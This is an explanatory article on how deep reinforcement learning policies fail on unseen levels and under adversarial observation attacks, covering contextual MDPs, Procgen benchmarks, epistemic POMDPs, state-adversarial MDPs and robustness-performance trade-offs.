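# How policies trained by deep reinforcement learning fail in new situations and under adversarial attack

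## What an RL policy is and what it means for one to generalise or be attacked

Reinforcement learning (RL) is a branch of machine learning in which a program, the agent, learns by trial and error how to act. The agent takes an action, its surroundings change, and it receives a number, the reward, that scores the outcome. It gradually learns to favour the actions that bring more reward. Deep RL uses a neural network to choose the actions. The trained network computes a function from what the agent observes to what it does, and this function is called a policy.

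*Learning to Play* (Plaat, 2026), a textbook on RL and games, describes two events that made deep RL famous. In 2013 a neural network learned to play Atari video games from screen pixels, and in March 2016 AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol, one of the strongest professional Go players, by four games to one. Policies as strong as these can still fail when a situation differs from their training, or when somebody searches for an input or an opponent that makes them fail. Researchers study the first problem as generalisation and the second as adversarial robustness.

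### States, observations, rewards and policies

The Atari game Pong has every element the theory requires. In the version that Farama's *Pong* documents, the agent controls the right paddle, the computer controls the left, and each tries to get the ball past the other.

The *state* is everything that determines what can happen next, which in Pong is in effect the contents of the console's 128 bytes of memory. The *observation* is what the agent receives, usually the screen, which has 210 by 160 pixels with three colour values each, from 0 to 255. A single frame leaves out part of the state because it does not show which way the ball is moving. The *action* is one of six joystick and button settings, one of which does nothing. The *reward* is +1 when the ball passes the opponent's paddle and −1 when it passes the agent's. An *episode* is one run of the game from start to finish.

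The *return* adds the rewards up. Murphy (2024), in *Reinforcement Learning*, defines the return from step *t* onwards as

Gₜ = rₜ + γrₜ₊₁ + γ²rₜ₊₂ + …

where r is the reward at each step and γ, the discount factor, lies between 0 and 1. With γ = 0.99, a reward of 1 that arrives after 15 steps counts as 0.86, and after 17 steps as 0.84, so the agent does slightly better to win the point sooner. With γ = 0 only the immediate reward counts. With γ = 1 the return is the plain total for the rest of the episode.

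A *policy*, written π(a | o), gives the probability of each action *a* for an observation *o*. A single frame doesn't show which way a ball is moving, so a policy often takes in several recent frames or carries memory from step to step. Training adjusts the network's weights to raise the expected return. The usual mathematical model is the Markov decision process (MDP), which has a set of states, a set of actions, and rules for the starting state, the next state and the reward. The next state depends only on the current state and action.

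A few methods come up repeatedly in the research on how policies fail:

- DQN (deep Q-network) trains a network, on a store of past experience, to estimate the return that each action will bring, and then takes the action with the highest estimate.
- PPO (proximal policy optimisation) adjusts the probabilities of the actions directly, in small steps, using episodes that the current policy has just played.
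- Self-play trains an agent against current or past copies of itself.
- Tree search looks ahead from the current position through possible moves and replies, and scores the positions it reaches. The Monte Carlo version in AlphaGo samples lines of play instead of trying them all.

### Families of environments and the generalisation gap

An agent trained in only one environment can score well there without learning anything general. Atari games are deterministic, so the same actions from the start produce the same game. According to the documentation of Gym, a software library of RL environments, an agent could therefore reach top scores by memorising one good sequence of actions and ignoring the screen. To prevent this, the current version of Pong repeats the previous action, instead of the chosen one, with probability 0.25. Exact memorisation then no longer works, but the agent is still trained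 and tested on the same game.

Measuring generalisation requires a collection of environments that share their rules and differ in some respect. *A Survey of Zero-shot Generalisation in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Kirk, Zhang and colleagues, 2021) models such a collection as a *contextual MDP*, which is an MDP with a context that stays the same throughout an episode and may change between episodes. The context can affect where the episode starts, how the environment responds, what the agent observes and what earns reward, but not which actions are available.

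Pong has two game modes and four difficulty settings, and each of the eight combinations could serve as a context. The survey's own example is Procgen, a suite of games from OpenAI in which a program generates the levels. In Procgen, the context is the level seed, the number from which the generator builds a level. The standard test trains a policy for 25 million steps on 200 fixed levels, then measures its return over the full range of levels the generator can produce. The test is *zero-shot*, meaning the policy gets no further training on the new levels.

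Write J(π, C) for the expected return of policy π, averaged over the contexts in a set C. The *generalisation gap* is then

Gap(π) = J(π, C for training) − J(π, C for testing).

A large gap means that much of the policy's skill on the training levels does not carry over to the test levels. A small gap is harder to interpret. A Pong policy that loses every point in every mode has a gap of zero, and a policy that loses some skill on the test levels can also have a gap of zero if those levels are easier. The size of the gap also means little if the training and test levels score rewards differently. Kirk and colleagues therefore recommend the gap as a supplement to the test score, though they see a use for it where predictability matters. Someone deploying a system in a new setting might prefer a policy with a lower test score and a smaller gap, because its behaviour in training better predicts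 its behaviour after deployment.

### New situations of the same kind and of a different kind

The 200 training levels in Procgen are a random sample from the same generator that produces the test levels. The test levels are therefore mostly new to the policy but come from the training distribution. Success on them shows that the policy has not simply memorised its training levels, but it doesn't show how a policy will perform outside its training distribution, for instance when one trained in a simulator has to control a real robot.

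The boundary between interpolation and extrapolation is easiest to see when the tester can set each feature separately. Suppose a modified version of Pong has adjustable ball speed and paddle length, and a policy is trained on a range of each. Testing it on new values inside both ranges is interpolation, and testing it on a faster ball than any in training is extrapolation. An intermediate case occurs when training included fast balls and short paddles but never the two together, and the test combines them.

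The tester cannot make these distinctions with a generator that accepts only a seed, and Kirk and colleagues consider this a weakness of benchmarks that rely on seeds alone. They also argue that a claim of "better generalisation" is incomplete unless it specifies the kind of change, because a method that helps with one kind may hurt with another.

### The four places where a shift can occur

A *distribution shift* is any difference between the situations in training and those in use. Kirk and colleagues sort these differences by which part of the environment varies: the starting state, the dynamics (how the environment responds to actions), the reward or the observation. In their example of a self-driving car, a new city changes where journeys start, a wet road changes how the car moves, a new destination changes what counts as success, and dusk changes what the cameras record.

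Wibowo, Santos and colleagues (2026), in *A Unified Taxonomy and Evaluation Framework for Distributional Shifts in Reinforcement Learning*, built a small test world in which they could change each part independently. It is a 30-by-30 grid with ten obstacles and one target. The agent moves one cell at a time or stays put, and it observes only the cells around it.

| Place of the shift | Before | After |
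|---|---|---|
| Starting state | The agent starts on the bottom side | The agent starts on the right side |
| Dynamics | Obstacles stand still | Obstacles move one cell at every step |
| Reward | −0.0001 per move, −10 for an obstacle, +10 for the target | −0.1 per move, −1 for an obstacle, +1 for the target |
| Observation | The view is centred on the agent | The view is offset by one cell in both directions |

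The change in the reward row raises the total penalty for a walk of forty moves from 0.004 to 4, which is more than the reward for reaching the target. The grid looks the same, so a fixed policy will behave as before and score worse. A test that varies the reward therefore usually has to give the policy some indication of the new goal.

Wibowo and colleagues made these changes in the middle of training and let the agent keep learning, whereas a zero-shot test makes the same kind of change between training and use. Wibowo and colleagues also add a fifth place where a change can occur, the implementation of the policy. For example, rounding the network's outputs to save computation can change which action ranks highest.

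A shift is a change in the environment's rules. If obstacles always moved one cell per step during training, that movement is part of the familiar dynamics, but a switch to two cells per step is a shift. How a shift is classified depends partly on convention. Kirk and colleagues treat a new background colour as a change of observation, while Wibowo and colleagues treat it as a change of starting state if it stays fixed for the whole episode.

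### What an attacker may change and know

The policy under attack is called the *victim*, and researchers normally hold its weights fixed while the attacker searches for a way to defeat it. A description of an attack has to include what the attacker may change, by how much and when, and what the attacker knows.

*Enhancing Security in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Wu, Wang and colleagues, 2025) lists the observations, the environment, the actions, the rewards and the policy network itself as possible targets of attack. In Pong, an *observation attack* alters the pixels that reach the policy while the ball and paddles stay where they are. Theorists model this situation as a state-adversarial MDP. An attack on the actions replaces the move that the policy chose. An attacker who controls the left paddle can also, without any tampering, train an *adversarial policy* for it, which is a second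 policy trained solely to beat this one opponent with legal moves.

In an observation attack, the *perturbation budget*, ε, is the largest change that the attacker may make to each input value, so that |o′ᵢ − oᵢ| ≤ ε for every value *i* in the observation. A Pong frame contains 100,800 values. With ε = 1 on the scale from 0 to 255, the attacker may shift every value by one unit, and a person would be unlikely to notice. Some experiments also restrict how many frames the attacker may change. Timing matters because, as Wu and colleagues note, the effect of an attack on an RL agent can take several steps to appear. A Pong agent has time to recover from a wrong move made while the ball is travelling away, but the same move just before contact loses the point. An adversarial policy has no ε and is limited only by the rules of the game.

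*Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), a report from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, provides the standard terms for how much an attacker knows. A *white-box* attacker has full knowledge of the system. Few real attackers do, and researchers study such attacks mainly to test a system against the worst adversary it could face. A *black-box* attacker knows little or nothing about the inside of the system, but may be able to send it queries and see its answers. A *grey-box* attacker falls somewhere in between and might, for example, know the network's design but not its weights. Work on game-playing policies often defines "black-box" more narrowly. There, a grey-box attacker can query the victim's network without seeing its weights, while a black-box attacker can only observe the victim's behaviour or prepare the attack on a substitute model.

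Poisoning happens during training, when the attacker corrupts the data or rewards from which the policy learns, while evasion happens after training and leaves the policy's weights unchanged. A backdoor needs access at both times, because the attacker plants a response to a trigger during training and presents the trigger later.

### Average-case and worst-case performance

Ordinary RL training maximises *average-case* performance, the expected return over the situations that training happens to produce. *Worst-case* performance is the lowest expected return that any permitted disturbance can cause. If Δ is the set of permitted disturbances and J(π, δ) the expected return of policy π under disturbance δ, then the worst case is the minimum of J(π, δ) over all δ in Δ. Robust RL, as Wu and colleagues set it out, looks for the policy that makes this minimum as high as possible:

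max over π of min over δ in Δ of J(π, δ).

A policy's average and worst-case performance can differ greatly. If a policy wins from 999 of 1,000 equally likely starting positions and loses from the last, its average win rate is 99.9 per cent, but an opponent who can choose the starting position beats it every time. Training does little to fix this, because the losing position occurs in only about one in a thousand episodes and barely affects the average. In a long game it may never occur, if neither the agent nor the copies it practises against play the moves that lead there. A high average score, even a superhuman one, is therefore evidence about the situations included in the average, but little evidence about the worst case. For two-player games, the corresponding worst-case measure is exploitability, which is how much more a best-responding opponent gains against the policy than against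 perfect play.

A worst-case figure applies only to a particular Δ, and a bigger budget can lower it but not raise it. Experiments also rarely find the true minimum. If an attack succeeds, the worst case is at least that bad, but a failed attack doesn't rule out that a different or longer search would succeed.

Novel situations and adversarial attacks are studied together because both take a policy beyond what its training covered, and Vassilev and colleagues name "novel or adversarial interactions" together as conditions that make failure more likely. The mathematics overlaps too, since an attacker's choice of disturbance is one more way for the situations in use to differ from those in training. The failures may still have different causes. An attacker picks an input because it defeats this particular policy, whereas nobody picks a new level for that reason. A new level can also look unlike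 anything in training, while an attacked frame can be within one unit per pixel value of a frame the policy has handled correctly thousands of times. A policy could therefore cope with unseen levels but fail when its pixels change slightly, or the reverse, so each ability needs its own test.

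## What has been proved about failure in new situations and under attack

Ghosh, Rahme and colleagues (2021) proved in *Why Generalization in RL is Difficult* that a policy can be the best possible one in every training situation and still be a poor choice for new situations from the same source, because training covers a limited number of situations. Other theoretical results concern attackers who alter what the policy observes. Some policies that are perfect without an attacker receive no reward with one, and in some environments no single policy performs best under attack from every starting state.

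### The zookeeper and the guessing game

Ghosh and colleagues introduce the problem with an imaginary robot that feeds the otters in a zoo. It trains in a limited number of zoos and must then find the otter enclosure in a new one. It can look through the enclosure windows, which succeeds 95 per cent of the time in any zoo, or read a hand-drawn map that unambiguously identifies the right enclosure. After enough practice, the robot's network reads every training map correctly. Ordinary RL therefore learns to use the map, because it works better than the windows in every training zoo.

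New maps are harder for the network to read. If it reads only 85 per cent of them correctly, the robot would do better to look through the windows, but training did not favour that strategy. With many more training zoos, the network might read new maps well enough to make using the map the better strategy.

To test the idea on a real network, Ghosh and colleagues turned image classification into an RL task. In each episode, the agent receives a picture of a clothing item from the standard FashionMNIST dataset and has to name which of ten categories it belongs to. A correct guess earns 0 and ends the episode. A wrong guess earns −1, and the agent guesses again at the same picture, up to 20 guesses in total. They trained a DQN agent on 10,000 pictures and tested it on new ones.

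On the training pictures, the best policy names the correct label on its first guess. DQN learned such a policy, which always gives the same answer to the same picture, so when it misclassifies a new picture, it repeats the wrong answer until time runs out. Ghosh and colleagues compared it with two variants, one that guesses at random after a first error and one that tries the labels from most to least likely. All three performed equally well on the training pictures, but the DQN policy did worst on new ones.

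To see roughly how large the effect is, suppose the first guess is right for 90 per cent of new pictures.

| Behaviour after a wrong first guess | Errors on a misread picture | Average cost over all pictures |
|---|---|---|
| Repeat the same label | 20 | 2.0 |
| Guess at random among all ten labels | 8.8 on average | 0.88 |
| Try each remaining label once | 1 to 9 | 0.1 to 0.9 |

The network classifies clothing equally well in all three rows, so the difference comes entirely from what the policy does after a wrong guess. This difference could not arise in ordinary image classification, which allows only one guess per picture. There, always choosing the most likely label would be the best strategy for new pictures too.

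### The epistemic POMDP

In a partially observable MDP, or POMDP, the observation leaves out part of the state, as a single Pong frame leaves out the direction of the ball. Ghosh and colleagues treat the guessing game as partially observable too, with the true labelling rule as the hidden part of the state. The picture determines the label, but many rules agree on the 10,000 training pictures and disagree on others, and a new picture does not show which rule is true. They call the resulting model the *epistemic POMDP* because the rule is hidden by a lack of knowledge rather than a defect in the observation.

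The epistemic POMDP starts from a prior P(M) over the environments M that might be the real one. The training data D rule out some environments and make others more likely, which gives the posterior P(M | D). Each episode takes place in a single environment drawn at random from this posterior. The agent observes the environment's states, but not which environment it is in.

Proposition 5.1 connects this model to performance in new situations. If the true environment is itself a draw from the prior, then for every policy π

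J(π in the epistemic POMDP) = E[ J(π in M) | D ].

The right-hand side is the policy's expected return in deployment, given the evidence from training. The two sides are equal because they average the same returns over the same posterior. The best policy for the epistemic POMDP is therefore also the best policy for new situations, and established results about POMDPs can be applied to generalisation.

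One of these results is that the best policy in a POMDP generally needs memory. In the guessing game, it has to remember which labels have failed. Another is that the best policy without memory may have to act at random. For the guessing game with γ = 1 and no limit on guesses, Ghosh and colleagues show that this policy chooses each label with a probability proportional to the square root of its probability of being correct. If one label has a probability of 90 per cent and the other nine share the rest equally, the policy picks the favourite half the time and makes 2.6 errors per picture on average. A policy that always picks the favourite would guess forever on one picture in ten.

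Ghosh and colleagues then construct small environments to show how badly the usual approach can fail. In the first, training leaves open whether the agent is in environment A or B. The action "stay" earns 0 in both, while "switch" earns 1 per step in A and loses a large amount in B. If the probability of A is 99 per cent and the loss in B is 199 per step, always switching has a 99 per cent chance of being the optimal policy, but its average reward per step is 0.99 × 1 − 0.01 × 199 = −1. Choosing between the two actions with equal probability loses half as much on average.

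In a second construction, the best action for a policy without memory is optimal in neither environment. Environments A and B are equally likely, and the agent can either stay or switch in one of two ways. The first way of switching earns 1 point in A and loses 2 in B, and the second does the reverse. Each loses half a point per step on average, so the policy should stay. An algorithm that found the optimal policy for each environment and then blended the two would never stay, because neither optimal policy does.

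Many RL algorithms reward a policy for some randomness, but a third construction shows that this is not a general solution, because randomness helps only at points where training has not determined the right action. The construction is a maze of 20 successive forks, with the exit at either the far left or the far right. Any other endpoint sends the agent back to the start. The best policy without memory chooses a side at random at the first fork and then keeps to it, so it finds the exit on half of its attempts. If it also takes a wrong turn 10 per cent of the time at each of the 19 later forks, its success rate drops below 7 per cent. A policy with no randomness follows the same route every time, so it never gets out of one of the two versions of the maze.

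The problem disappears if a single policy is optimal in every environment that the training data allow. Ghosh and colleagues show that it can remain if the policy is optimal in almost every such environment, as the first construction illustrates. They also used the theory to derive a training method, LEEP, which links several policies trained on overlapping samples of levels. LEEP outscored PPO on new levels in three of four Procgen games.

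### A guarantee for copied policies

Guarantees that a policy will do well in new situations exist too, but they need strong assumptions. Weltevrede, Spaan and colleagues (2025), in *How Ensembles of Distilled Policies Improve Generalisation in Reinforcement Learning*, studied policy distillation, in which a freshly initialised network, the student, learns to reproduce the actions of a policy that has finished training, the teacher. Earlier researchers had noticed that the student sometimes does better than the teacher in new situations. Weltevrede and colleagues prove a limit on how far an average of N such students can fall short of the optimal policy π* in the test situations:

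J(π*) − J(students) ≤ L_R / [(1 − γ)(1 − γL_T(1 + L_π))] × (κC₁ + C₂/√N).

The three constants marked L measure how sharply the reward, the next state and the students' output can change when their inputs change slightly. C₁ and C₂ depend on the network design, the data and the states that the optimal policy visits. The bound holds with whatever probability the user chooses, and a higher probability makes C₂ larger.

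The remaining quantity, κ, measures how well the training situations cover the test situations. Weltevrede and colleagues explain it with a simulated robot arm that must move its hand to a goal. In training, the arm's shoulder sits at one of a few evenly spaced positions on a circle around the goal, and in the test it can sit anywhere on the circle. The correct movements for these positions differ only by a rotation. κ is the largest distance from any rotation to the nearest one in training. For rotations in a plane, κ is 1.41 with two training positions, 0.77 with four and 0.39 with eight. The table lists these values with the returns that Weltevrede and colleagues measured for a single student.

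| Shoulder positions in training | κ | Return in training | Return in new positions |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1.41 | 1.17 | 0.39 |
| 4 | 0.77 | 1.17 | 0.78 |
| 8 | 0.39 | 1.16 | 1.11 |

The training return barely changes from row to row, so it does not reveal the differences in the last column. Averaging over more students also helped. With four positions, averaging over 10 students raised the test return from 0.78 to 0.86, and averaging over 100 raised it to 0.98.

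The proof assumes that the teacher acts optimally in every training situation, although it may be arbitrarily bad elsewhere. The students are infinitely wide networks trained on every state the teacher meets. A symmetry such as rotation must relate the test situations to the training situations without changing the best action. The environment must also be smooth enough that γL_T(1 + L_π) stays below 1, which is a severe condition. If γ = 0.99 and L_T = 1, meaning that small differences between states neither grow nor shrink over time, the policy's output can change by only about 0.01 per unit change in the state, so the policy can hardly react to the state.

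Weltevrede and colleagues acknowledge that such an upper bound can be too large to be informative, but they take practical advice from the theorem, which is to average several students and train them on varied data. They tested this advice where the theorem's assumptions fail. When the arm's starting pose also varied, adding data from random poses in the same training situations raised the test return from 0.39 to 0.49. Adding data from poses chosen to complete the symmetry raised it to 0.48, so variety seems to matter more than the symmetry on which the proof depends. In a grid world of four connected rooms, which has no obvious symmetry, ten students trained on varied data generalised better than their teacher.

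### The state-adversarial MDP

The theorems discussed so far concern new situations without an attacker. *Robust Deep Reinforcement Learning against Adversarial Perturbations on State Observations* (Zhang, Chen and colleagues, 2020) provided the corresponding theory for an attacker who alters what the policy observes.

The *state-adversarial MDP* of Zhang and colleagues extends an ordinary MDP by giving each state s a set B(s) of states that the attacker may show the policy in place of s. With a perturbation budget ε, B(s) contains every state within ε of s. The attacker is a function ν that picks one member of B(s) for each s. The policy draws its action from π(a | ν(s)), while the environment moves on from the true state s. Zhang and colleagues assume that ν depends only on the current state and stays the same over time. An ordinary POMDP cannot represent this attacker, because observation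 errors in a POMDP follow fixed probabilities, whereas the attacker picks the worst error for the policy it is attacking.

Their first main result is that anyone who knows the environment can compute how a fixed policy performs against the strongest attacker. The worst-case value V(s), the expected return from state s under the most damaging ν, satisfies

V(s) = min over ŝ in B(s) of Σₐ π(a | ŝ) Σₛ′ p(s′ | s, a) [R(s, a, s′) + γV(s′)].

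The calculation starts with any guess for V, applies the right-hand side to every state, and repeats. Each round multiplies the largest error by at most γ, so the values converge. With γ = 0.99, the error at least halves every 69 rounds.

This is practical only for small environments, because each round must check every permitted observation of every state. With ε = 1, the attacker can lower, keep or raise each value in a Pong frame, which gives about 3 to the power of 100,800 versions of a single frame. The strongest attacker against a game-playing network therefore exists in theory, but nobody can find it by exhaustive search.

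### An environment with no best policy

Zhang and colleagues use a three-state environment to show how an attacker affects the idea of an optimal policy. The states S1, S2 and S3 form a ring, and at each step the agent either stays or moves to the next state. It earns 1 for leaving S1 or for staying in S2 or S3, and 0 otherwise. With a discount factor of γ = 0.99, the maximum discounted return from any state is 100. The attacker can show the agent any of the three states in place of the true one.

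| Policy | Value without attacker (S1, S2, S3) | Value under the strongest attacker (S1, S2, S3) |
|---|---|---|
| Move in S1, stay in S2 and S3 | 100, 100, 100 | 0, 0, 0 |
| Always stay | 0, 100, 100 | 0, 100, 100 |
| Always move | 33.7, 33.0, 33.3 | 33.7, 33.0, 33.3 |
| Stay or move with equal probability | 50, 50, 50 | 50, 50, 50 |

The policy in the first row works perfectly without an attacker but becomes worthless under attack. The attacker shows the agent S2 whenever it is in S1, which makes it stay, and S1 whenever it is in S2 or S3, which makes it move. The policies in the other rows don't depend on observations, so they lose nothing under attack.

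In an ordinary MDP, some deterministic policy, one that always takes the same action in the same state, is at least as good as any random one. This is not always true under attack. In the example, none of the eight deterministic policies matches the coin flip in all three states. Six of them stay in some states and move in others, and the attacker reduces their scores to zero. Always staying scores below the coin flip in S1, and always moving scores below it in every state.

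Always staying earns twice as much as the coin flip from S2 and S3, so the coin flip is not the best policy overall either. A policy can earn 100 from those two states only if it stays whatever it observes, even when the attacker shows it S1. But such a policy also stays when it really is in S1, where it earns nothing and the coin flip earns 50. So no single policy is best in every state, and Zhang and colleagues conclude that an optimal policy does not always exist in a state-adversarial MDP.

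Someone who knows how often episodes begin in each state can still rank the policies by their average. If all three starts are equally likely, always staying averages 67 and flipping a coin averages 50. The proof also covers only policies without memory, and Zhang and colleagues left policies that use the episode's history for later work.

### A limit on the damage

A policy that behaves in nearly the same way whatever the attacker shows it should lose little, and Zhang and colleagues put a number on this. They measure the change in behaviour by the total variation distance, which is the largest difference between the probabilities that two distributions give to the same set of actions. It runs from 0 for identical behaviour to 1 for behaviour with no action in common. Let D be the largest total variation distance between π(· | s) and π(· | ŝ), over all states s and all permitted observations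 ŝ. The value that the policy loses to the strongest attacker, from any state, is then at most

2[1 + γ/(1 − γ)²] × R_max × D,

where R_max is the largest reward, positive or negative, that a single step can bring.

At γ = 0.99, the term γ/(1 − γ)² equals 9,900, and the constant in front of R_max is 19,802. If rewards lie between −1 and 1, the value of a state lies between −100 and 100, so no attack can reduce it by more than 200. The bound is therefore informative only if D is below 200/19,802, or about 1 per cent, which means the attacker cannot shift the action probabilities by more than that in any state. At γ = 0.9, where rewards more than a few dozen steps away have little effect on the value, the constant falls to 182 and the threshold rises to about 11 per cent.

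The bound is even less useful for policies like DQN's, which always take the action with the highest estimated value. For these policies, D is 1 if any permitted change alters the chosen action and 0 otherwise.

Zhang and colleagues use the bound mainly to motivate a training method. They add a penalty to the training objective that grows with the change in behaviour under perturbation, and policies trained with it withstood strong attacks better in most of their tests. The guarantee is weaker for this method than in the theorem. The theorem uses the largest change over all states, while the penalty adds up changes only over the states that occurred in training, and an attacker may be able to lead the policy to other states.

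### Why attacking a fixed policy is an ordinary RL problem

Finding the best attack on a fixed policy is itself a standard RL problem. Zhang and colleagues prove this for altered observations by constructing an MDP in which the attacker is the agent:

- its states are the true states of the original environment;
- its action in state s is the observation ŝ that it shows to the victim;
- the next state follows p̂(s′ | s, ŝ) = Σₐ π(a | ŝ) p(s′ | s, a), which combines the victim's response with the environment's;
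- its reward is the victim's reward with the sign reversed, and a large penalty keeps it inside B(s).

The third item matters most. Because π does not change, the victim responds to a given observation with fixed probabilities, and the attacker can treat that response as part of the environment's randomness. Known results about ordinary MDPs therefore apply, so an optimal attack exists and can be deterministic. An attacker can search for it with PPO, DQN or any other RL method, and doesn't need access to the victim's weights if it can run enough episodes against the victim. Venkatesh, Sun and Zheng (2026) rely on this result in *Pessimistic-Behavior / Greedy-Target Q-Learning against Adversarial State Perturbations*, where they freeze a trained policy and train a DQN to attack it.

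The same reasoning applies to an attacker who alters the victim's actions (*Action Robust Reinforcement Learning via Optimal Adversary Aware Policy Optimization*, 2025). It also applies to one who alters the environment's dynamics (*Robust Markov Decision Processes*, 2026), provided that the attacker's choice in one state does not restrict its choices in others, a condition called s-rectangularity.

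An opponent in a two-player game also faces an ordinary MDP if the victim's policy π is fixed. When the opponent plays b in state s, the next state is s′ with probability Σₐ π(a | s) p(s′ | s, a, b), where a is the victim's move. With π fixed, this probability depends only on s, b and s′. If the victim has memory, the state must include the contents of that memory. If the game hides information from the opponent, the problem becomes a POMDP. If the victim keeps learning, the transition probabilities change and the reduction no longer holds.

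The reduction guarantees that a best attack exists, but that attack may achieve nothing. For example, no attack works against the coin-flip policy in the three-state ring. In a two-player game where one side's gain is the other's loss, even the best opponent gains nothing extra against perfect play.

The defender has a harder problem, because each change to the policy also changes the best attack on it. The repeated calculation that evaluates a fixed policy therefore does not carry over directly. Venkatesh and colleagues examine a defence that builds worst-case reasoning into the learning rule. They cite a proof that this rule is not a contraction in general, so its errors may not shrink from round to round, and there may be no stable set of values for it to reach.

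### Whether robustness costs performance

In the three-state ring, the policy that is best without an attacker is the worst with one. Li, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Optimal Adversarial Robust Reinforcement Learning with Infinity Measurement Error*, argue that this conflict does not exist in most realistic tasks. The attacker in the ring can replace a state with one that calls for a different action. In their model, the attacker may show only states in which the best action is the same as in the true state. The policy that is optimal without an attacker then takes the right action whatever it observes, so it is also optimal under attack.

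The argument depends on how often the restriction holds. Li, Zhang and colleagues prove that it can fail only within a distance ε of states where two or more actions tie for best, or of certain points where the value of an action jumps. They consider such states very rare in complex tasks. This is plausible for an Atari frame in which each pixel changes by at most one unit, since the altered frame still shows the same scene.

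A less favourable case is the example Zhang and colleagues use to illustrate their work, in which a car plans its route from an inaccurate position reading and may hit a wall. Two positions within the sensor's margin of error can require different steering. Where the best action changes gradually from left to right, the two regions meet at a boundary where both actions are equally good, and the restriction fails in a strip on both sides of it. The strip may be a small part of the state space, but an attacker has good reason to steer the victim into it.

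If the optimal policy is robust, the vulnerability of trained policies needs another explanation. Li, Zhang and colleagues attribute it to how training measures error. DQN reduces the average error of its estimated returns. They construct an environment in which an estimate can have an arbitrarily small average error and choose the wrong action in almost no states. Even so, nearly every state has one of these misjudged states within the attacker's reach.

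For example, suppose that states lie on a line from 0 to 1 and that the policy errs only in 50 intervals, each 0.00001 wide and spaced 0.02 apart. The policy is right in 99.95 per cent of states, but every state lies within about 0.01 of an error, so an attacker with ε = 0.01 can cause a mistake almost anywhere. This cannot happen in the paper's environment if the largest error is small, rather than just the average. An attacker can then succeed only in a region about 2ε wide. The paper therefore proposes training against the largest error. The result proves that estimates this vulnerable can exist even when their average error is low, but leaves open whether ordinary training produces them.

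In *On the Tension Between Optimality and Adversarial Robustness in Policy Optimization*, several of the same researchers (Li, Lv and colleagues, 2025) found that the conflict returns during training. They kept the restriction on the attacker, so ordinary training and training against the strongest attacker still share the same ideal policy. But neither method is sure to reach it, because both adjust the policy in small steps that improve the objective and can stop where no small step helps.

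Li, Lv and colleagues prove that training against an attacker converges to a stopping point if the gradients are smooth and bounded, their random noise is limited, and the estimated value function is locally strongly convex. They also construct an environment in which the robust stopping point earns less than half as much as the ordinary one, when both returns are measured from that of the worst possible policy. They attribute this gap to the many poor stopping points that a strong attacker adds to the path of training.

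Their measurements fit this account. On Ant, a simulated four-legged robot, training against an attacker lowered the return without an attack from 5,381 to 1,709 but raised the return under the worst attack they tried from −3,107 to 1,648. They suggest varying the attacker's strength during training to avoid the poor stopping points.

Venkatesh and colleagues allow the attacker to show the agent a state whose best action differs from that of the true state. Such an attacker can exploit even a perfectly accurate estimate of returns, by choosing a state whose best action is a poor one in the true state. The defence they study keeps a list of all true states consistent with the observations and actions so far, and takes the action whose worst value over that list is highest. The agent must know the attacker's budget, or at least an upper limit on it.

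Such caution reduces the agent's reward when nobody is attacking. Suppose that a fast route earns 10 in the true state but −100 in another state on the list, while a slow route earns 4 in both. Under the rule, the agent takes the slow route and earns 6 less than it would have on the fast one. In the small grid world that Venkatesh and colleagues tested, the list rarely shrank to a single state, and the agent remained overly cautious even without an attacker.

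These results are compatible because they concern different kinds of attack. If the attacker can disguise a state as one that needs a different action, robustness may require giving up some performance. Otherwise, the best policy is also the most robust, though training may not find it.

### From theorems to failure rates

None of these theorems predicts how often a trained network will fail. In the zookeeper example, the right strategy depends on whether the network reads more or fewer than 95 per cent of new maps correctly, which only a test on new maps can show. The epistemic POMDP would give the expected return exactly, but it requires a probability for every environment that fits the training data. Nobody can compute these probabilities for a game played from pixels, so Ghosh and colleagues used four random samples of the training levels instead.

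Proofs about one particular network are possible, but they can be far too pessimistic. Zhang and colleagues used a method that calculates a limit on how far an attacker with a given budget can move a network's outputs. If the limit is small enough, the chosen action cannot change. For one Pong policy that they had trained to resist attack, the method could not guarantee that any of its actions would stay the same, yet the policy kept the maximum score of 21 under a ten-step attack guided by the network's gradients. The true worst case for that policy lies between what the calculated limit allows and what the attack achieved.

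## Tests on levels the policy has never played

Researchers usually train a policy on some program-generated levels and test it on others without further training. They vary the number of training levels to find out how many the policy needs before it plays new levels as well as familiar ones. In simple video games it can need thousands, and policies trained on a few hundred often do much worse on new levels. Policies trained on millions of varied tasks have succeeded at many games they never practised, although those games use the same kinds of objects and the same physics as the training games.

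### From fixed games to generated levels

RL researchers were late to adopt this design. Kirk and colleagues point out that the classic benchmarks, such as the Atari games, evaluate a policy in the same environment it trained in, whereas researchers in other branches of machine learning routinely keep test data separate from training data.

In 2018, several groups tested policies on levels they had not trained on. A group including Chiyuan Zhang and Oriol Vinyals found that policies could overfit to surprisingly large training sets, learning features of those levels that did not carry over to others. Niels Justesen and colleagues found strong overfitting in four generated games modelled on classic video games. OpenAI divided the levels of *Sonic the Hedgehog* into a training set and a test set, but the game has few levels, and policies learned too little from them for anyone to measure progress.

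CoinRun, which OpenAI released in December 2018, generates its levels automatically, so researchers can have as many training and test levels as an experiment needs. The player starts at the far left and has to reach a coin at the far right, past saws, chasms and patrolling enemies. The generator chooses the number and type of platform sections and the positions of crates and obstacles.

### How many levels a policy needs

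Cobbe, Hesse and colleagues (2020), in *Leveraging Procedural Generation to Benchmark Reinforcement Learning*, extended the idea in Procgen, a benchmark of 16 games that includes CoinRun. In Maze a mouse looks for cheese, in Heist a thief collects coloured keys to open locks, and in StarPilot a spaceship dodges enemy fire. In every game the policy receives a 64 by 64 pixel colour image and chooses among the same 15 actions. The generator varies the layout, the artwork and the placement or timing of objects, while the rules stay the same.

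The standard test with 200 training levels uses Procgen's easy setting. In their main experiment, Cobbe and colleagues used the hard setting and built several training sets for each game, ranging from 100 to 100,000 levels. They trained PPO for 200 million steps on each set and tested the policies on new levels.

Policies overfitted strongly to the small sets in almost every game, and closing the gap between training and new levels took as many as 10,000 training levels. The total amount of practice was the same for every set size, so a policy spent an average of 2 million steps on each level when trained on 100 levels, but only 20,000 when trained on 10,000 levels. The improvement on new levels therefore came from the variety of training levels rather than extra practice.

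In many games, once the training set passed a certain size, adding levels also raised the return on the training levels themselves, whereas in most machine learning a larger training set is harder to fit. Cobbe and colleagues attribute the difference to an implicit curriculum, in which skills learned on some levels help with others. Their results from training on a single level support this explanation. They trained PPO on one difficult level in each of eight games, and its average return was still zero after 200 million steps.

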